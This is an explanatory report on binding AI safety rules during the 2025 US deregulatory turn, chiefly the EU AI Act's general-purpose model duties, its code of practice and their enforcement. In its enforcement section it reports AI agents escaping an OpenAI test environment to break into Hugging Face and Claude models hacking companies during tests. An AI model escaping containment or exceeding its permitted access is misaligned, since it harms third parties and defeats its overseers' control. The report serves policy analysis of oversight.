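# Jurisdictions That Kept or Added Binding AI Safety Rules During the 2025 Deregulatory Turn

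## The US policy shift of 2025 and what counts as departing from it

Until about 2023, most governments regulated artificial intelligence (AI) through older laws on privacy, product safety or discrimination. Since then, a growing number have made rules specifically for AI, including safety rules meant to prevent serious harm from AI models or products built on them. The United States adopted safety requirements early, but in January 2025 a new federal administration withdrew them, and over the following months it urged other governments to regulate less. Some of those governments also retreated from regulation that year, and "deregulatory turn" covers both the US withdrawal and these retreats. The European Union, South Korea, China, several US states and some smaller countries nevertheless kept binding AI rules or added new ones.

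### Models, systems and compute thresholds

An AI model is a trained program, a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted by processing data. An AI system is a product with a model inside it, such as a chatbot or software that ranks job applicants. Rules for systems usually depend on the use, so the same software may be heavily regulated in a hospital and not at all in a game. Rules for models apply to the company that trained the model, however its customers later use it.

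The AI Act, the EU's general AI law of 2024, uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean a model that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many products. This includes a language model that translates, writes software and answers chemistry questions, but not a model that only reads X-ray images. "Frontier model" is a looser term for one of the most capable models at a given time, so a model stops being one when better models appear, even if it hasn't changed. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon.

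Legislators who want to bind only the most capable models need a threshold that companies can check before releasing a model. Most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The US federal order of 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A modern data-centre chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so ten thousand such chips at full speed would reach 10²⁵ in about twelve days and 10²⁶ in about four months. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom work at full speed.

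Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability. As training methods improve, a later model can match an earlier one with a fraction of the compute. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses some capable models and covers others that have long been ordinary.

### The federal sequence of 2025

The requirements that the administration withdrew came from Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, which Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can reach private companies where Congress has already given the president that power, but the next president can revoke it. *The global race for AI* (Barfield, 2025), an AFP survey of national AI rules, called the order largely voluntary but noted that it required major developers such as OpenAI to share safety assessments and other vital information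 with the federal government. That reporting duty came closest to a safety rule for frontier models.

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation, but does not mention AI.

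Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told three advisers to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden order. If they found a measure that obstructed the new policy, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so, and grant every available exemption in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan.

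On 11 February, Vice President JD Vance promoted the policy abroad at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and hoped for a "deregulatory flavor" in the conference's conversations (The Hill, *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit*, 2025). The speech is the clearest evidence that Washington wanted other governments to deregulate too. Vance said he had not come to discuss AI safety, adding, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity" (Nover, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). Associated Press (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. More than 60 nations signed the summit's joint statement, but the United States did not.

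The administration's side then lost in Congress. US states can pass their own AI laws unless federal law overrides (preempts) them. The House of Representatives had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the Republican budget bill. Senate rules bar provisions with a mainly non-budgetary purpose from such a bill, so Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium to require states to comply with a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican critic of the idea, to cut the pause to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during a 27-hour voting session, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the provision, with only Thom Tillis of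 North Carolina voting to keep it. Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

*Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a Senate Commerce Committee release from the Democratic co-sponsor Maria Cantwell, counts 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. Cantwell, herself an opponent, put the broadband money at stake at $42 billion. The amount at risk may have been smaller, because Inside Privacy's account ties the condition only to additional funding. The 99–1 vote also does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI freely, since Cantwell looked forward to a federal framework in the same release.

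The action plan followed on 23 July. In it, the White House wrote that the Biden order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced in the policy database AGORA). It recommended that agencies identify and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, that the government review the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the previous administration for theories of liability that burden AI, and that agencies consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funding. But it also wrote that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

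The plan still included safety proposals. The White House called for research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), the control of AI systems and their robustness to attack. It also wanted the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, to help agencies evaluate models. These proposals put no duty on developers, and AGORA's editors classify the plan as applying mainly to the government itself.

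By December the conciliatory line on the states had gone. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December, appears as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, so this one works through other levers:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
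- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list lose part of their remaining broadband money, so far as federal law allows, and agencies may make other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules, and the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal consumer law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
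- Two presidential advisers had to draft a preemption statute for Congress. The draft could not touch otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data-centre infrastructure (general permitting reforms aside) or on a state's own purchase and use of AI.

The order's funding condition resembles the one the Senate removed in July, so the order gave the executive branch, by weaker means, some of what Congress had refused.

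### Federal policy in 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposal for the missing federal statute, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to Xiaotong Sun's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* (University of Turku), states would keep authority over consumer protection and procurement, but could not regulate model development or make developers liable for misuse by third parties. The White House also discouraged Congress from creating a new federal AI regulator. AGORA's entry *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), based on a copy from July, still lists the framework as not enacted.

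The administration then moved some way back towards oversight. On 2 June Trump signed an order under which the government can vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if developers agree. Less than two weeks earlier, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026), he had postponed a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) treats the June order as part of the administration's deregulatory policy but also finds continuity with Biden, whose White House had secured voluntary testing commitments from AI developers in 2023. Outsiders could not easily judge the scheme because the government had not published its terms. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition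 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, asked Trump to release them.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls the accord voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable, that it leaves open the possibility of making it law later, and that Microsoft's chief executive attended without signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"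 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing.

Going into December 2026, federal policy on frontier safety consists of voluntary pre-release vetting and a voluntary accord, alongside the 2025 order against state laws. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms, partly, according to voter surveys, because of worries about AI and data centres. The new Congress may change federal policy once its members take their seats in January 2027, but Trump keeps his veto.

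### The claim that other jurisdictions follow the US

Other governments had reasons to loosen their AI rules along with Washington. Most leading AI developers are American, and a government that regulates them on its own risks losing their investment or the early release of their products. Since the Paris summit, it also risks a dispute with the US administration. Some early evidence pointed that way. Barfield's February 2025 survey reports that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, argued that AI should be "tested" before anyone regulates it, and finds no specific AI law in India.

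The strong version of this expectation is the tight-correlation claim: when the US loosens AI rules, other jurisdictions usually do so too, soon and to a similar degree. As premises it runs:

1. From January 2025 the US federal government loosened its AI safety rules.
2. When the US loosens its AI rules, other jurisdictions usually loosen theirs.
3. They do so soon.
4. They do so to a similar degree.
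5. Therefore, by December 2026, most jurisdictions that had binding AI safety rules in January 2025, or were close to adopting them, should have dropped them or emptied them of most of their content.

The first premise is true, but the change was smaller than the rhetoric on either side suggests. Biden's order mostly gave instructions to agencies, with one notable reporting duty for developers, and even the Action Plan described it only as foreshadowing a regulatory regime. The US went from very little binding federal safety law to practically none. This complicates the fourth premise, because "a similar degree" could mean a similar step or a similar end point. A government that repealed a tenth of a long statute might take a larger step than the US did and still have far more binding law than the US ever had. The end point is the better measure, since a company cares mostly about which duties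 remain. Partial cuts and delays still count as weaker evidence for the claim.

"Soon" also needs a limit. December 2026 is nearly two years after the revocation. A defender of the claim could reply that parliaments are slow and that the real retreat will come in 2027 or 2028, and the record to date cannot rule that out. But a claim about such a slow drift would not be much use for predicting what a government will do within a year or two of a change in Washington.

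A fair test of whether jurisdictions usually follow the US starts with those that had binding AI safety rules or a serious proposal for them, including those that then held back. Most countries had no such rules in January 2025 and have none now, so they have not followed the US. Counting them as followers would make the claim seem true only because there are so many of them. Counting only the places that kept or added rules would make any claim of correlation look false.

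Similar timing also doesn't show that one government copied another, since both may have loosened their rules in response to the same industry complaints. Regulatory traditions may plausibly matter more than what Washington does. In an essay for the University of Turku, Sun starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's division of regulation into a market-driven regime in the US, a rights-oriented one in the EU and a state-led one in China, and finds that each broadly kept to its approach from 2025 to early 2026. Sun also cites Wenlong Li's objection that these categories hide conflicts within each regime and the gap between a legal text and its enforcement, which is a good reason to examine duties and powers individually before sorting countries into camps.

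### In force, applicable, enforceable

A law is in force once it legally exists, applicable once people must obey its duties, and enforceable once an authority can act against those who do not. Legislators often set these dates months or years apart to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

The AI Act shows the gaps between entry into force, application and enforcement. It entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from 2 February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, but enforcement of the model duties began only on 2 August 2026. For a year, a provider could break those duties and face no fine from the European Commission. The EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 offers providers a way to show that they meet them. Published accounts often blur the stages. *Global AI Regulation Shifts*, an otherwise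 useful comparison of Korean, American and European steps in early 2025, describes several of the Act's provisions as "coming into force" on 2 February 2025. Those provisions began to apply on that date, but the Act had entered into force six months earlier.

A rule is enforceable if an authority could enforce it, even if no one has ever received an order or a fine under it. This may be the case with a new law.

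### Five tests for divergence

Divergence means keeping or adding binding AI safety rules while US federal policy moved the other way. Five questions decide whether a given rule counts, each with an example:

1. Is there a legal duty? The White House accord fails, because a company that ignores it breaks no law.
2. Is the duty about safety? China's measures of September 2025 on labelling AI-generated content fail: they bind companies, but they govern content.
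3. Does the duty apply now? South Korea's AI Basic Act failed throughout 2025, because the National Assembly had passed it in December 2024 with effect from January 2026.
4. Can an authority punish a breach? Japan's AI law of 2025 fails, because it has no penalties.
5. Did the jurisdiction keep the rule from before January 2025, or add it afterwards? The EU kept its AI Act of 2024, while California added SB 53, a law on risk-mitigation duties for large AI developers, in September 2025.

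A rule must pass the first four tests to count as full divergence. Punishment in the fourth test includes binding orders and exclusion from the market as well as fines. This matters for laws with a grace period, such as South Korea's, during which duties apply but fines do not. Whether a law passes the fourth test during that period depends on which other powers the authority holds.

The second test involves the most judgement because many AI rules serve several purposes. A duty to label synthetic video, for example, might prevent a serious fraud. A duty passes the test if it aims to prevent serious harm from what a model or system can do. Duties to assess a model for dangerous capabilities, secure it against theft or report serious incidents pass, while copyright rules and industrial subsidies do not. Rules on discrimination by automated decision systems are borderline, and including them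 will show more divergence than counting only rules on catastrophic risk.

The fifth test separates stronger evidence from weaker and excludes nothing. Keeping an old law may take no decision, since a statute remains law until it is repealed, and repeal is slow in most systems. South Korea's Act counts as a kept law because the Assembly passed it 25 days before Trump took office. The vote cannot have been a response to the new US policy, though the government's later choice to let the Act take effect on time can be evidence about US influence. Adding a law after January 2025 takes a new majority at a time when the US position is public and companies can cite it, so an added rule is stronger evidence against tight correlation than a kept one. Laws that a legislature reopened after January 2025, amended and largely kept fall between the two, because legislators had the chance to follow Washington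 by cutting them.

US states need their own category. They make their own laws and can pass all five tests, but the federal government has more direct means of pressure against them than against any foreign country, including lawsuits, grant conditions and, if Congress agrees, preemption. A state legislature may also resist Washington for reasons of party politics that have no parallel in Brussels or Seoul. The tight-correlation claim is usually of interest as a claim about other countries. State laws are evidence about the limits of federal pressure at home, so including them in a count of countries would overstate divergence abroad.

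## The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models and the code of practice

The EU let the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models take effect a little over six months after Trump revoked the Biden order. Articles 51 to 55 set out these duties briefly, and most of the practical detail is in the code of practice and in guidelines that the European Commission, the EU's executive, published in the summer of 2025.

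### Which companies and which models

The Act puts its model duties on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether or not the company charges for the model, and wherever it is based. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. A bank in Milan that builds a chatbot on another company's model has its own duties for the chatbot, but the model's provider keeps the duties for the model.

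The Act defines general-purpose models loosely, so the Commission has given companies measurable criteria. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) cites the Act's preamble, under which a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* then introduced simpler technical criteria. Under the main one, a model counts if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Ten thousand modern chips could do that much arithmetic in under three hours. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, however much compute its training used.

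Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them (South Korea set its own threshold at 10²⁶). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent expert advisers. An annex to the Act lists the criteria the Commission should weigh, including benchmark results and the model's size and reach. The Act presumes a high reach once the provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

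Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk and the extra duties apply.

### One model through the thresholds

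Meta's Llama 3.1 family, which the company released in July 2024, makes a convenient example, because Meta published the models' sizes and the amount of training data. Most leading developers now keep these figures secret. Training processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token costs roughly six operations per parameter: two when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct the parameters. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate is

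6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which agrees with the total that Meta itself published. The same formula gives the figures for the two smaller models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Status under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | general-purpose |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | general-purpose |
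| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | general-purpose, presumed systemic risk |

All three models are well above 10²³, but only the largest passes 10²⁵. The 70B model reaches about 63% of the systemic-risk threshold, so Meta would have to meet the extra obligations for it only if the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. A company planning a training run the size of the 405B model's knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold, so the two-week notification period starts before training ends.

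According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules became enforceable in August 2026 for new models and will become enforceable in August 2027 for existing ones. Meta released Llama 3.1 before the duties took effect in August 2025, so the Commission can't enforce them for that model until 2 August 2027. It could enforce them from August 2026 for a model with identical figures released in September 2025.

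The guidelines also treat a company that further trains someone else's model as the provider of the modified version if the extra training uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 405B model, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than an ordinary customer would use.

### Duties on every provider

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to do four things. They must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. They must tell companies that build on the model enough about its abilities and limits for those companies to meet their own obligations under the Act, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect authors' decisions to opt out of having their work used. And they must publish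 a summary of the training content. IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* describes the form for this summary, in which providers list their main data collections and explain their other sources.

Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, whom the authorities can contact and who keeps the documentation available. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the representative requirement unless their models carry systemic risk.

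Few of the duties in Article 53 count as safety rules. The copyright policy and the training summary protect authors. The documentation helps a regulator investigate a dangerous model, but it doesn't prevent harm by itself. Article 53 alone would be mostly a transparency law, so the case that the EU diverged from the deregulatory turn depends mostly on Article 55.

### Extra duties for systemic risk

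Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harmful things, and they must document the results.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release and use.
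- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.
- They must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

All of these aim to prevent serious harm from what a model can do. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission has in mind incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, models that escape human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights.

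Article 55 gives little detail on how much providers must do. It sets no level of risk above which they must hold back a model, and they do not need the Commission's approval before a release. Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" could justify either a thorough programme or a minimal one. The EU used the code of practice to address this vagueness.

### Drafting the code

The Act called for codes of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, small businesses, academics, safety researchers, rightsholders and civil society groups. The experts finished on 10 July, about ten weeks late.

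Much of the dispute during drafting was over which risks a provider must always assess and which it may treat as optional. In March 2025 several of the politicians who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated it for the member states. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei and Artigas, 2025), they asked for a code that protects society against systemic risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and urged her to reject any draft that did not. The final code partly met this request by making assessment compulsory for four risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation). For others, including risks to fundamental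 rights, a signatory must run a process to decide whether its model poses them.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, in time for the August 2025 duties and despite objections from Washington. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The confirmation came months after Vance's Paris speech, so it is some evidence that the EU resisted US pressure. It isn't strong evidence, because the Act already required the Commission to produce a code or replace it with its own rules.

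### What the code commits a signatory to

The code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers and correspond to Article 53, and the first of them comes with a standard form for the documentation. The safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. It contains ten commitments:

1. Write a safety and security framework that sets out how the company will manage systemic risks, keep it up to date and give the AI Office access to it.
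2. Identify the systemic risks of each model, always including the four compulsory ones, and describe scenarios in which they could occur.
3. Analyse each risk through model evaluations, estimates of likelihood and severity, and monitoring after release. In most cases independent outside evaluators must test the model too.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that the company defined in advance, and go ahead only if they are.
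5. Apply safety mitigations, for example filtering the training data, blocking dangerous answers or releasing the model to a few users first.
6. Protect the model against theft by outsiders and by insiders.
7. Send the AI Office a report on the model, covering the risks, the evaluations and the mitigations, when it goes on the market.
8. Assign responsibility for systemic risk to named levels of the company and give those people enough resources.
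9. Report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm.
10. Keep records of all this, and publish summaries where others need them to reduce the risks.

The code's safety and security chapter is much more specific than the Act. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines in days. Article 55 also requires evaluation without specifying who must do it, while the code provides for outside evaluators. Virkkunen has described outside testing as an obligation under the Act itself, which is accurate for the code's signatories but less clearly so for a company that chose another way to comply.

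The fourth commitment is the weakest because the company sets its own standard of acceptable risk, though the AI Office sees that standard and can question it. A company that wrote lax criteria and followed them would technically comply with the commitment, and the Commission would have to argue that the criteria themselves fall short of the Act.

### What a signature gives a provider

A provider's duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act are the same whether or not it signs the code, so the code itself would not count as a legal duty. Until European standards bodies publish formal technical standards, a signatory may use the code to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission focuses its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which makes its requirements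 more predictable and reduces paperwork.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign the code must show compliance in some other way. It has to persuade the AI Office that its own measures are good enough, and under the Commission's guidelines it may receive more requests for information. Bertuzzi reports that signatories are also expected to receive smaller fines. This has a basis in the Act, which requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Signing gives no immunity, though, and a signatory that breaks its commitments makes the Commission's case easier to prove, since the Commission can compare what the company did with what it promised.

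### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code as of September 2026. Most are small or specialised, such as the French start-up Pleias and the image-model company Black Forest Labs, and probably have no model trained with anywhere near 10²⁵ FLOP. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reported about 26 names in August 2025. A few minor companies have since left the list, but all the large developers on the first list remain.

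There is no official list of frontier developers to compare it with, so the table uses thirteen companies that train large general-purpose models, including the best-known Chinese developers.

| Developer | Country | Position on the code, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | US | signed all three chapters |
| Mistral AI | France | signed all three chapters |
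| xAI | US | signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | US | refused |
| Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu | China | not on the list |

Six of the thirteen developers signed the whole code, and seven signed the safety chapter. The common claim that "most frontier developers" signed is therefore barely true of the safety chapter and false of the whole code. Among the five American companies competing to build the most capable model, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in full, xAI signed the safety chapter, and Meta signed neither. If the five Chinese companies are added, only four of the ten signed even the safety chapter. It would be accurate to say that "most leading American developers" signed.

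Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the code because it would hinder innovation and Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Newswav reports. Google also had concerns about how EU rules would affect innovation, but it signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright provisions. It therefore has the same safety commitments under the code as a full signatory, but must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

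Meta refused to sign the European code but later signed the White House accord, which covers some of the same ground. One plausible reason is that the accord is unenforceable, while the code describes how to comply with a law backed by fines.

The Chinese developers haven't given comparable public reasons for not signing the code. The Act still applies to any of them that offer their models in the EU, as it does to other providers.

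### From grace period to enforcement

For the first year the Commission relied on cooperation. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes that year as a period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards before the Commission could demand information, access to models or recalls. Cooperation varied by company. In May 2026, according to KFGO, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that OpenAI was proactively offering access, while "good exchanges" with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

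The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as originally scheduled, although a package of amendments had just postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), require access to a model in order to evaluate it (Article 92), and order a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93). Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information or answering it misleadingly.

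Incidents at two American companies came to light just before that date. In July, AI agents (systems that act on their own, such as by running commands on a computer) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

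The companies' duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, though the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to report. Accounts differ on whether they met this duty. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) quotes Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Foo (2026) reports that Commission officials told Reuters on 31 July that both companies had informed them bilaterally before the news became public. The officials' account is better evidence because they were describing what their own office had received, while Benifei, as a member of parliament, may not have known. The fuller version of the Reuters story, on Euronext, quotes one official as adding that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

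The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month, but published accounts disagree about the day. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose models, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law-firm note on Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right because two outlets had reported the requests by 26 August. Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* placed the first use of the new powers "this week", which began on Monday 24 August.

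Sources differ on how many companies received requests. Borak counts more than 30 in the US, Europe and Asia, while Euractiv reports more than 30 copyright requests alone. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen gave figures of about ten companies for safety and about twenty for copyright. These add up to roughly Borak's total, so Euractiv's figure probably includes the safety requests. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients.

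The safety questions followed Article 55 closely. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It also sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. According to Virkkunen's October remarks, reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, since containment had failed in July. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the training summary or had ignored informal enquiries.

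The requests for information were the mildest formal tool available. The AI Office titled them "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests, with additional Article 55 questions for providers whose models carry systemic risk. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had replied by 9 November and that the AI Office was analysing the answers.

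### Whether the Act reaches a test environment

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, and questioned whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient before sending its requests.

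Lawyers who doubt the Commission's reach rely on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market. On this reading, an agent that broke out of a pre-release test was still part of the test, and any harm it did falls under other laws, such as those against hacking.

The Commission has at least three replies. The exemption ends once a company releases a model, so it wouldn't protect later tests on that model. It also excludes testing "in real world conditions", which arguably covers a test in which an agent attacks a real company, even though nobody planned that. And Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would be odd if the Act covered nothing before release. This last reply is strongest when the company already sells a model with systemic risk, since it owes Article 55 duties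 anyway, and weaker for a wholly new model that the company has never offered to anyone.

Whether the rules cover agents at all looks more settled. The European Commission's help desk for the Act takes the view that the existing definitions are enough, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system.

Much therefore depends on which models were involved and whether Europeans could already buy them. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had corrected their practices. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

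Virkkunen acknowledged that both companies had reported incidents, but complained that the reports did not give a full picture and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. When ECO asked what could follow, she replied that the first steps are always requests for information but that the Commission could also open investigations. This suggests that what Euronews called an investigation in October was still information gathering, without a formal proceeding.

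As of early December 2026, the public record shows no further step against either company, such as a fine, an order to restrict a model or a Commission evaluation under Article 92. The latest measure under the Act is a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which began to apply on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

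### The objection that providers grade themselves

Three European non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders in the autumn of 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell co-signed the letter. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims, for instance on compute use and evaluation results, and to escalate from information requests to stronger measures if needed, up to fines and removal from the market.

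The objection describes the system accurately. A provider calculates its own training compute and notifies the Commission when it crosses 10²⁵ FLOP. It runs most of its own evaluations, chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk and writes the report on the result. It also decides whether an event was a serious incident. A company that undercounts its compute, or tests only for dangers it expects to pass, could look compliant on paper. The summer's events add another difficulty, because even a company acting in good faith can't report what it hasn't noticed. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

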